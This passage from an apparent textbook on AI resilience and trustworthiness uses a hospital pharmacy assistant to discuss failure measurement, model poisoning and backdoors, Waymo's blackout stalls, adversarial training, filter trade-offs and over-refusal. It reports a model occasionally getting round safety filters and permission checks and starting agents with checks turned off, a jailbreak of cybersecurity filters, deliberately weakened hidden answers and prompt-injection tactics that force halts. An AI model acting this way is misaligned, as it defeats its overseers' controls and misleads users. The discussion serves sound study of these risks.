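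If the assistant returns to service with records that omit the telephone orders, it will place those orders again. The draft uses "protective recovery" to mean ensuring that recovery does not itself cause an unacceptable loss. The hospital might, for example, have pharmacists approve the assistant's proposed orders for a day before restoring its permission to submit them.

*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) treats learning from failure as part of resilience, along with anticipating disruption, absorbing shocks and recovering. After the Monday incident, the vendor could add the misread invoices to its tests and ask the provider for notice of the next change.

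### Measuring lost capability

Engineers can measure the cost of an incident as the area between full and actual performance over time. Let C(t) be the service's performance at time t, as a share of full performance. The capability lost between the start of the incident and its end at time T is

L = ∫ (1 − C(t)) dt, from 0 to T

If time is in hours, L is in capability-hours, and losing the whole service for one hour is a loss of one capability-hour. Suppose that nobody notices the Monday fault and the provider happens to correct it ten hours later. The table compares this case with two others in which the assistant stops as soon as the fault appears and the repair takes five hours.

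| What happens | Hours the assistant runs, out of ten | Lost capability |
|---|---|---|
| Performance falls by 40 per cent and nobody notices for ten hours | 10 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| The assistant stops, and manual ordering at 70 per cent covers five hours | 5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| The assistant stops, and nobody orders anything for five hours | 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

A vendor who reported uptime, the share of time a system is running, would report 100% for the unnoticed fault, even though it causes more than twice the loss of the immediate stop with manual ordering. If staff notice the fault after h hours and then order by hand for five hours, the loss is 0.4h + 1.5, so each hour's delay in noticing adds 0.4. Detection can therefore matter more than uptime, provided there is a fallback. Without one, the immediate stop causes the largest loss of the three cases.

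The measure fails to distinguish an hour without dressings from an hour without insulin. It also counts a wrong order as no worse than a missing one, although a wrong order can injure somebody. Brtis and colleagues list alternatives, including the greatest depth of an outage, its greatest length, and the ratio over time of the capability provided to the minimum needed. If the wards can manage on 65 per cent of normal ordering, manual ordering at 70 per cent always meets the minimum, whereas the unnoticed fault keeps ordering below it for ten hours. If only one measure can be used, Brtis and colleagues suggest the expected availability of the required capability, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

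### What is different about AI

An AI system can fail while its output still looks normal. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls this silent degradation. One possible cause is distribution shift. For instance, when a lender moves into a new group of customers, its model may keep scoring every loan application on time, but less and less accurately. A monitor that checks only whether the service responds will not detect this. Performance can also drift because a provider has changed the model, as in the Monday incident. Some models give different outputs for identical inputs, which makes failures harder to investigate, because a technician who runs Monday's invoice through the model again may get the right quantity.

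One of Shelby's remedies is to test the live system regularly on cases with known answers. The pharmacy could feed the assistant ten old invoices every morning. If a fault affects 40 per cent of invoices at random, the chance that all ten tests miss it is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. If it affects 2 per cent, the chance is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. A small set of tests therefore catches common faults quickly but can miss a rare one for days.

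Restarting often clears a fault in an ordinary program, but it doesn't repair a poisoned model, because the same weights are reloaded. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes how poisoning can happen in federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server that combines them. A malicious participant can send changes that make the model less accurate or plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only with certain inputs. The server never sees the local data, so it has trouble telling an attack from legitimate but unusual data. If a group of hospitals trained the assistant this way, the changes from a children's hospital might look as unusual as an attacker's. To recover, the vendor would need to know when the poisoning began and have a version of the model from before then, which might lack months of legitimate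 training.

Many products also rely on the same few model providers. Shelby points out that a fault at one provider would reach all its customers at once, and that no single firm can see how much the rest of its industry depends on that provider. This shared dependence can undermine a fallback that looks independent. For example, a pharmacist who phones the wholesaler during an outage may find that the wholesaler's order system runs on the same provider's model. A vendor can reduce its dependence by building the product so that another model can take over, but it would need to test that model in advance.

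People can lose the skill to take over. Shelby argues that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control", and calls it fictional if the firm has shut down the manual process or let it decay. Suppose the pharmacy's experienced staff leave over three years and their replacements manage only 30 per cent of normal ordering by hand. Five hours of manual ordering then loses 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 capability-hours, nearly as much as the fault that nobody noticed. The written procedure may be unchanged, so only an exercise would reveal the decline.

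### A proposal for financial firms

British financial regulators' operational resilience rules, fully in force since 2025, require firms to plan for failures. A firm must identify its important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it can accept. It must then map the people and systems each service needs and show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

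Shelby proposes bringing AI into this system. In Shelby's account, rules on trustworthy AI concern whether a model is safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules concern whether the service survives when the model fails. (ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines "trustworthy" more broadly, to include resilience.) A bank could satisfy the rules on trustworthy AI and still have no way to continue without its model provider.

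The proposal has five steps. The firm lists the AI components behind each important service and sorts them by how critical they are and how easily it could manage without them. It extends its impact tolerances to cover correctness as well as outages, tests its fallbacks by using them, and adds up its dependence on each provider across all its services. For the pharmacy assistant, the limits might be four hours without ordering and 2 per cent of orders with the wrong quantity. The Monday fault would exceed the limit on wrong quantities but not the limit on time without ordering.

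Sorting AI systems into four risk tiers can change a firm's decisions. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers but still employs enough people to take the calls, so it has a fallback to rehearse. If the bank cuts those jobs to save money, the chatbot moves towards the highest tier even though its software hasn't changed. In another example, a bank replaces the fixed rules that screen payments with a trained model and discards the rules. The model goes straight into the highest tier, and the bank must either accept the risk openly or pay to maintain a simple set of rules as a fallback.

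Shelby accepts that existing rules already apply to AI, so the gap is in what firms do. The evidence for the size of that gap is thin, because Shelby reports that the teams responsible for AI and for resilience rarely share a register but gives no count of firms, and the examples are stylised. The case for measuring correctness is stronger because it follows from how models fail, but measuring correctness is also the hardest part to carry out. Shelby concedes that a firm can monitor a model it runs itself much more easily than one it rents, which the provider may change without notice.

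### Deciding when to stop

An autonomous system may have to decide whether to continue after damage. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, built a program that makes this decision for a robot under cyberattack. They tested it on a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, which had to drive to a target or carry a water bottle between tables. The simulated attacks stopped or slowed the robot's wheels, arms or grippers.

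The program repeatedly checks whether the attacker has compromised any device that the current task requires. Driving requires the wheels but not the arms. It also checks whether performance is still above a threshold, using the estimate

ψ = e^−(a·m + b·n)

Here m is the number of compromised devices that the task requires, n is the number of other compromised devices, and a and b set how much each kind lowers performance. If either check fails, the program looks for devices it can free from the attack so that both checks pass. If it finds none, the robot halts.

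The eight scenarios covered the possible combinations of these conditions. With b at 0.2, an attack on both arms cut estimated performance to e^−0.4, or 0.67, which was below the threshold of 0.72, so the robot halted on its way to the target even though its wheels were unaffected. When the program freed one arm, performance rose to about 0.82 and the robot finished. In another run, the attacker slowed the left wheels and an arm, the program freed the wheels, and the task took only 1.8 seconds longer. The robot also halted in a run where performance stayed at 0.86, above the threshold of 0.8, because the program does not let the robot continue with a required device compromised.

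Imrell and colleagues conclude that the program behaves as its underlying theory predicts, although their table and text are inconsistent about whether the robot finished in one scenario. The experiment checks the program's logic but gives little idea of how a real robot would perform. The researchers assumed that the robot detects every attack and that every available remedy works, which removes the step that caused the most trouble in the Monday incident. They also chose the thresholds by hand and did not simulate ordinary faults such as a worn motor. Halting is a reasonable last resort for a robot in an empty room but can be dangerous for a vehicle on a public road.

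### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

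A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. In an invented example, 40 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, or 80 in total. At 70 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. At 100, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The fallback had worked in smaller outages, but a large power cut made many cars need it at once.

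According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest.

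The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. It reports 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most were reported after Waymo had suspended its service. A disabled Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo's hotline, which was supposed to help clear stalled cars, was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold.

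Neither side's count measures the harm precisely. Waymo's figure for stops includes cars in ordinary traffic jams, as the company pointed out, and the city's staff were too busy to record every incident. But the delayed ambulance shows that stopping is not always a safe state. Waiting at a dark junction is a sensible precaution for a single car, but when many cars do it at once, they can block the streets that ambulances need.

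Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for new rules to address. SFMTA disagreed and asked the state to require operators to have emergency plans that are scaled to the size of their fleets and tested in exercises with the city. The city has the better argument, because Waymo's changes deal mainly with power cuts and the next emergency may be of another kind. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argued that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. The hotline had also failed the city in June 2025, when Waymo dealt with the problem only after a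 text from the mayor.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. They let emergency officials tell an operator to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. During the power cut, the city had twice asked companies to keep away from a fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. The new rules make such requests legally binding, but a car waiting for an overloaded remote worker may be unable to obey.

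### A good crash record and a freeway ban

Waymo's crash rate is low, but it doesn't capture failures such as a stationary car delaying an ambulance. According to the company's September 2026 figures, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. An independent study found a smaller reduction, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

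On 11 November 2026, California's DMV nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a traffic break, in which police hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

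The crash record and the ban are compatible, because poor performance in a rare situation may barely change an average over all miles. Suppose that one mile in 10,000, or about 27,000 of the 271 million, runs through a freeway construction zone. Human drivers would have about 0.1 injury crashes over those miles. If Waymo's cars were twenty times as dangerous there, they would add about two crashes to the 185, and the overall reduction would still round to 82 per cent.

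Pausing only the freeway rides is a form of graceful degradation, since it removes the part of the service where the fault appeared and keeps the rest. Deciding when to resume them is harder. Potter notes that this was the second halt in 2026 over highway safety problems, so the return to service after the first halt did not last. To justify another return, Waymo would need evidence from construction zones and traffic breaks, which more miles on city streets would not provide.

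## Where improving one property harms another

Waymo made its service safer but less available by pausing freeway trips. Improving one property often harms another, and NIST tells organisations to expect such trade-offs. It adds that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake in the particular setting. Some of the harm is unavoidable, while some comes from hurried or crude design.

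### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, usually at some cost in accuracy on ordinary inputs. Standard training minimises the expected loss, here over pairs of an input x and its correct label y:

minimise over θ: E[L(x, y; θ)]

Adversarial training first adds to each input whichever change δ does the most damage, from a permitted set Δ:

minimise over θ: E[max L(x + δ, y; θ)], over all δ in Δ

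For images, Δ might allow a slight change in the brightness of every pixel. The second formula averages the loss over ordinary inputs but uses the worst allowed version of each, so it lies between expected loss and worst-case loss.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to prove that robustness and accuracy can require different models. In the pharmacy, a similar task might be deciding whether an email really comes from a wholesaler. The program has one strong sign, whether the bank details match the hospital's records, which is right 95 per cent of the time. It also has 10,000 weak signs, such as how often particular words appear. Each is a number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for genuine emails and −0.03 for forged ones.

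A single weak sign is right only slightly more than half the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average is right 99.87 per cent of the time. Standard training will therefore favour the weak signs. An adversary who can shift each of them by 0.06 in the wrong direction moves the mean to −0.03, and the average is then right only 0.13 per cent of the time. The strong sign is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse it. A program that uses only the strong sign is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

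A cleverer program can't avoid this conflict. A program that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary emails gets only 1 per cent of them wrong. The strong sign is wrong for 5 per cent, so when the strong and weak signs disagree, the program can follow the strong one at most a fifth of the time. The adversary can create the same disagreement in the 95 per cent of cases where the strong sign is right, and the program then gets at most a fifth of those right, or 19 per cent of all emails. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself. The program would need better information, such as a message authentication code attached by genuine wholesalers, which would be both accurate and hard to forge.

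*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) divides a model's error under attack into ordinary mistakes and inputs that the model gets right but that a small change can push across its decision boundary. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets a developer accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other.

In recent measurements, adversarial training still substantially reduced image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary models of the same or similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests. The average loss on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 8.5 points. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 62.1 per cent under attack.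 The gap between the average robust ImageNet model and the best ordinary model of the year fell from 25 points in 2019 to under 14 in 2024. The comparison includes no robust models newer than 2024.

Stronger adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images while adding very little protection against attacks. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), allowing larger changes to images during training cut accuracy on unaltered images from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent, while accuracy under attack rose only from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent.

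Developers can reduce the trade-off by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. In Bunzel's largest test, of 98 models, a hybrid of this kind came closest to the best ordinary model, trailing it by 4.3 points. Larger models may also help. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in model size lowers the average success rate of attacks by about 13 points. However, that average includes random noise, masks and other corruptions, so it is better evidence about accidents than about attacks tailored to the model.

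### Blocking harmful requests and serving honest users

A filter that blocks harmful requests will also block some legitimate ones. Suppose a vendor's customers send 100,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its filter catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It blocks about 10 attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests. Only about one flagged request in a hundred is an attack, because legitimate requests are far more common. For half of the flagged requests to be attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only one legitimate request in 10,000.

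A second filter could recheck the flagged requests. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first filter's, the pair would still stop 9.8 attacks on average but would block only 10 honest users. In practice the errors will overlap, because whatever makes one filter flag a request often makes another flag it too.

How strict the filter should be depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, H the harm if an attack gets through, and c the cost of blocking an honest user. Blocking is worthwhile when

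p > c / (H + c)

If H is 1,000 times c, the vendor should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. Almost all the people it blocks near that threshold will be honest.

Anthropic, an AI developer, followed similar reasoning when it released its language model Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its cybersecurity filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer.

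Estimates of how often this happened depend on what people asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks, while another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, puts the rate in ordinary use at around 5 per cent.

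With more time, Anthropic could have avoided much of the loss in usefulness caused by its biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same request could come from a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker, so the company's approach in those fields is to check who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a later model released as Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Mythos 5.1, with looser filters, for vetted users.

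A model can refuse many requests without being good at recognising dangerous ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about protein design, grouped in sets of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein or its source was. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. The paper also subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless requests from its rate on the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 79 percentage points, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65 per cent smaller than for earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the risky requests.

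This score has a weakness, because even the riskiest of the 141 requests described legitimate research, so refusing them was not always right. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse. Three models refused almost none of them, so their low refusal rates elsewhere are not evidence of good judgement.

When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model refused malicious requests more reliably than its predecessor in cybersecurity tests for a coding agent, but also refused more harmless ones. Developers can sometimes improve on both measures at once. A month later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal of any recent model.

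### Patching quickly and testing again

Once an attack becomes public, every day without a patch gives adversaries another chance to use it. But retraining a model to resist one attack can change its behaviour on unrelated inputs, so the vendor can no longer rely fully on its earlier safety tests.

Suppose a full retest of the pharmacy assistant takes 20 days and the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a day. Waiting for the retest carries an 18 per cent risk of an attack (1 − 0.99^20). The vendor estimates that an untested patch has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous dosing fault. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the vendor should patch at once. If the dosing fault would be four times as harmful, waiting is slightly better, because the expected harm from patching at once is 0.20 (0.05 × 4), compared with 0.18 from waiting. The vendor will seldom know these probabilities and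 harms well enough to settle such a close case this way.

A quick fix for one problem can cause another, as happened with Fable 5. Soon after its release, researchers at Amazon reported a way round its cybersecurity filters. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. According to the company, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same software flaws. If that is right, the new filter hindered honest programmers for a small gain in security.

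Vendors can ease this conflict by surrounding the model with parts they can change quickly. The pharmacy assistant's vendor could update an email filter to catch the new trick within hours and temporarily withdraw the assistant's permission to change delivery addresses. Neither step alters the model, so the vendor has less to retest before acting and can spend the full 20 days on a permanent repair. These steps still need a short check, because a filter that discards genuine shortage notices could leave the hospital without medicines.

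### Stopping when in doubt and staying available

NIST lists the ability to shut a system down as one practical approach to safety, but a shutdown triggered by a false alarm interrupts the service needlessly. Suppose the pharmacy assistant halts whenever an email appears to contain a prompt injection. If it receives 200 genuine emails a week and the detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them, the chance of at least one needless halt in a week is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent.

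An adversary can also trigger the halt on purpose. She can keep the pharmacy on manual ordering by sending one email with an obvious injection every morning. She doesn't have to get past any defence, and the attack becomes more reliable as the detector improves.

Refusals are especially disruptive in tasks with many steps. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a language model runs a sequence of scientific tools, one refusal ends the sequence. If a model refuses 2 per cent of steps at random, it finishes a 20-step task about 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20).

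Some shutdowns are broader than necessary because the operator cannot make them narrower. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

A good design stops only the part that is in doubt. The assistant could set the suspicious email aside for a pharmacist and keep ordering from other suppliers, so the adversary would only delay one email. The hospital can reserve a complete halt for signs that someone has taken control of the assistant, though it still needs a working fallback for that case.

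### Openness and secrecy

Explaining how a system's safeguards work helps users and auditors, but it also helps people trying to get past them. Lin and colleagues note that transparency, which helps with debugging and trust, can also reveal a model's weaknesses. NIST points out the opposite danger, that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair.

Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against one kind of request. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying it had made the model less effective for people developing advanced language models, because it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. In a later statement, reproduced on Willison's weblog, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said hidden safeguards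 could be narrower, with very few wrongful refusals, and quicker to release.

Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. According to Fortune (2026), it also warned that users might see more wrongful refusals while it refined its filters. The reversal was sensible despite that drawback. A user who doesn't know about a hidden limit can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best effort, and an outside tester may report the weakened result as the model's true ability.

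Keeping a trained filter's exact limits secret may delay an attacker, but the vendor shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. Anyone who can send the filter enough requests can search for one that gets through. Engineers can publish the algorithm for a message authentication code because its security depends only on the key, but a trained filter has no such key.

Vendors can tell users that a filter has acted, and why, without publishing its exact limits. They can also give auditors fuller access. Weidener and colleagues similarly withheld the text of their 15 harmful requests but published each model's results and a cryptographic fingerprint of every request. A researcher who obtains the text through an approved channel can use the fingerprints to confirm that it is unchanged.

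### Detailed logs and privacy

If an AI assistant orders the wrong medicine, the vendor's engineers need logs showing which email it read, what the stock record contained and which version of the model was running. Security staff need similar logs to detect attacks that are visible only across many requests. But these logs also hold information that a thief could steal or an employee could misuse.

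Deciding how long to keep logs is difficult because keeping them longer helps with investigating attacks but exposes more data in a break-in. Fable 5 came with a requirement to retain data for 30 days, according to thezvi. A hospital that kept its logs for only 30 days could not use them to investigate an attack that began 40 days earlier. But if it logged 200 orders a week, a break-in would expose about 860 orders with 30 days of logs and about 10,400 with a year of logs.

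Patients can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. If only one patient in a small hospital takes a certain drug, the order identifies her. A data scientist interviewed for *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a similar concern about using browsing histories to identify people. Removing more detail can protect privacy better, but NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy where data are sparse.

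A reasonable compromise for the pharmacy is to log order numbers, model versions and references to emails, and leave patient records in the clinical system. The hospital could encrypt the full text of each exchange so that opening it during an investigation takes two people. Investigators would still see private information, but routine maintenance would no longer expose it.

### Which conflicts are inherent

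A conflict is inherent if no design could improve one property without harming the other, given the same information and resources. If a rival product does better on both, the conflict probably comes from the design. On RefusalBench, Opus 4.7 refused more harmless requests than its predecessors and was no better at detecting risky ones, which looks like a design problem.

The email task is designed so that accuracy and robustness must conflict, but nobody has shown that they must conflict in image recognition generally. People recognise photographs accurately, and tiny changes to the pixels rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a model could be both accurate and robust on such images, and suggest that current models may lose accuracy because they depend on fragile patterns.

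If a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker send the same words, a filter that checks only those words can't tell them apart, however well it is trained. Vetting users helps by adding information, but it takes time and excludes people who can't prove who they are. Similarly, any log detailed enough to reconstruct a patient's order also reveals that order to whoever reads the log.

A pharmacy that shuts down over one strange email mainly has a design problem, as does a vendor that has to retrain its whole model to block one phrase.

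### How practitioners rank the qualities

When two qualities still conflict, someone has to decide which matters more. Wang and colleagues asked 15 practitioners at 15 companies to rate nine qualities from 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important). The study first appeared in 2024, and its 2026 version adds a survey of 50 other practitioners.

| Quality | Ratings from the 15 practitioners |
|---|---|
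| Correctness | 11 gave it 5, and the other 4 gave it 4 |
| Robustness | 12 gave it 4 or 5 |
| Efficiency | 11 gave it 4 or 5 |
| Maintainability | 9 gave it 4 or 5 |
| Fairness | 10 gave it 1 or 2 |
| Explainability, privacy, deployability, scalability | Ratings covered the whole scale |

Correctness ranked first overall, but not always in practice. One practitioner in advertising and online shopping said that more than 30 per cent of users abandon a search that takes over a second, so a slower, more accurate model may be worth less than a faster one. Another, whose models prepare business reports in advance, rated efficiency 1. The 50 survey respondents largely agreed (4.16 out of 5 on average) that builders of real-time products put speed and cost first, as long as correctness stays acceptable.

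The law can also change how engineers rank these properties. One who works on financial fraud rated fairness 5 because the company could face legal action if women received lower credit scores than men with similar histories. Ratings elsewhere may have been low partly because unfairness cost those companies little.

The researchers studied only fifteen people, found through personal contacts and referrals, so the sample can't represent a whole industry. They also counted safety and security under robustness, so the ratings don't show how practitioners would choose between them.

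### One measure for several properties

Limiting what an agent may do can improve several properties at once. Suppose the hospital's ordering software enforces the cap of a week's supply and rejects any order that goes to an unfamiliar address or includes a medicine outside an approved list. These limits contain honest mistakes, reduce the harm from a forged email, and leave staff with less to fix afterwards. If the hospital also restricts which records the assistant can read, a thief who takes control of the assistant learns less about patients.

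The limits can also reduce wrongful refusals, because they make a successful attack less harmful. If they cut that harm from 1,000 times the harm of blocking an honest user to 100 times, the threshold for blocking a request rises from about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is an attack to about 1 in 100. The filter can then let more doubtful requests through.

The hospital should enforce these limits outside the model. Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, Mythos 5.1 got round safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, or started other agents with those checks turned off. An instruction in the assistant's prompt to order no more than a week's supply would therefore be weaker than a rule in ordering software that the assistant can't change. But a well-enforced rule also makes more work for pharmacists, who will have to approve larger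 orders before a long holiday or during an epidemic.

Dividing a product into separate services has similar benefits. A fraud-detection engineer told Wang and colleagues that financial clients want the smallest possible component for each function, so that one failure doesn't affect other critical operations. If the pharmacy's vendor keeps the email reader separate from the part that submits orders, it can shut down or patch the reader after an attack while orders based on stock records continue. The vendor must still test the connection between the two before switching the reader back on.

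## How trustworthiness depends on the other properties and on evidence

A vendor can limit what its assistant may do, but the hospital still needs a way to check whether the limits work. The ISO/IEC definition makes this part of trustworthiness by requiring a system to meet expectations "in a verifiable way". Suppose two vendors sell identical assistants that never place a dangerous order. One vendor keeps its test results and lets customers examine them, while the other deletes them. The assistants are equally safe, but only the one with test results is trustworthy, because nobody can show that the other is safe.

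The definition does not specify who must be able to verify that the expectations are met. The model provider's engineers can inspect things that the vendor cannot, and the vendor can inspect things that the hospital cannot. Since the expectations belong to stakeholders such as the pharmacists, it makes sense to ask whether the pharmacists can check the vendor's claims, directly or through someone they have good reason to believe.

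### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. A pharmacist who stops checking an AI assistant's orders after three months without noticing a problem trusts the assistant, whatever its error rate. Staff at another hospital may recheck every order from an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than they do, which duplicates work and may lead them, when tired, to "correct" an order that was right. A campaign to increase trust in AI might help the second hospital but would make the first more dangerous. It is better to aim for trust that rises and falls with the evidence of trustworthiness.

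Openness about how a system works can increase trust in it without making it more trustworthy. NIST expects transparency to increase people's confidence in a system, but warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. A pharmacist might therefore accept a bad ordering method because it was explained clearly.

Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. A nurse relies on a lift when she acts on the expectation that it will work. When she trusts a colleague to check the insulin, she also expects him to take her dependence on him seriously. If he forgets, she can feel betrayed, ask for his reasons and blame him, whereas she can only be annoyed if the lift breaks down. On this view, software has no goodwill and cannot take responsibility, so calling AI "trustworthy" is a mistake and may help a company shift blame from its managers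 to its product.

The standards use "trustworthiness" in a sense that does not require goodwill, since ISO/IEC applies the word to data, products and services as well as to organisations. The objection is then mostly about the choice of word. An AI agent can also produce an apology and a list of reasons, which a lift cannot, but this does not fully answer the objection, because the agent does not have to compensate anyone or face a disciplinary hearing. It is still useful, then, for the hospital to ask who will answer for a wrong order. According to ISO/IEC, responsibility of this kind can come from regulation, an agreement or delegation, so the hospital can settle part of it in the contract.

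### Ways of combining the properties

A buyer choosing between products may want to combine each product's properties into one verdict. Suppose a hospital scores two AI assistants from 0 to 1. Assistant A gets 0.95 for safety, 0.95 for reliability and 0.30 for security, and assistant B gets 0.70 for each.

| Method | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist with a pass mark of 0.60 | Fails on security | Passes |
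| Average | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Assistant A has the higher average because its high scores offset its poor security. In use, those strengths may not make up for poor security, since an adversary who can redirect the orders can make an otherwise accurate assistant dangerous. The checklist doesn't let high scores offset a low one, but its result depends on the pass mark. At 0.75, assistant A fails on one property and assistant B fails on all three.

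Taking the minimum fits NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. It draws attention to the property that most needs work, but it ignores the others, so an assistant with 0.30 for all three properties would tie with assistant A. The minimum also gives odd results when a property hardly matters. NIST points out that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. For example, a program that reorders paper towels doesn't need to explain itself well.

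A buyer could take another method from NIST's diagram of the characteristics, which shows "valid and reliable" as the base under the others and "accountable and transparent" in a box beside them all. The buyer would first check whether a product does its job, and examine its privacy and fairness only if it does. This saves effort, but reliability also depends on the characteristics above it in the diagram. For example, a reliability figure from a trial without malicious emails holds only while nobody sends the product malicious emails, which is a matter of security.

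A more basic problem with all these methods is that the scores don't measure comparable things. Suppose assistant A got 0.30 for security because it blocked three of ten test attacks. If the seven successful attacks were variations on one trick, the vendor could count kinds of attack instead and claim 0.75 for blocking three of the four. The average would rise to 0.88 and the product would pass the checklist, although it hadn't changed and an adversary could still use the trick that works. Even with a reliability score of 0.95, a pharmacy that places 200 orders a week will get ten wrong ones if the score means that 95 per cent of orders are correct.

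Scores can help a buyer notice a weak point, but NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and a single score doesn't show those judgements or how one property depends on another. A buyer can see the dependencies better in a written argument.

### Building an assurance case

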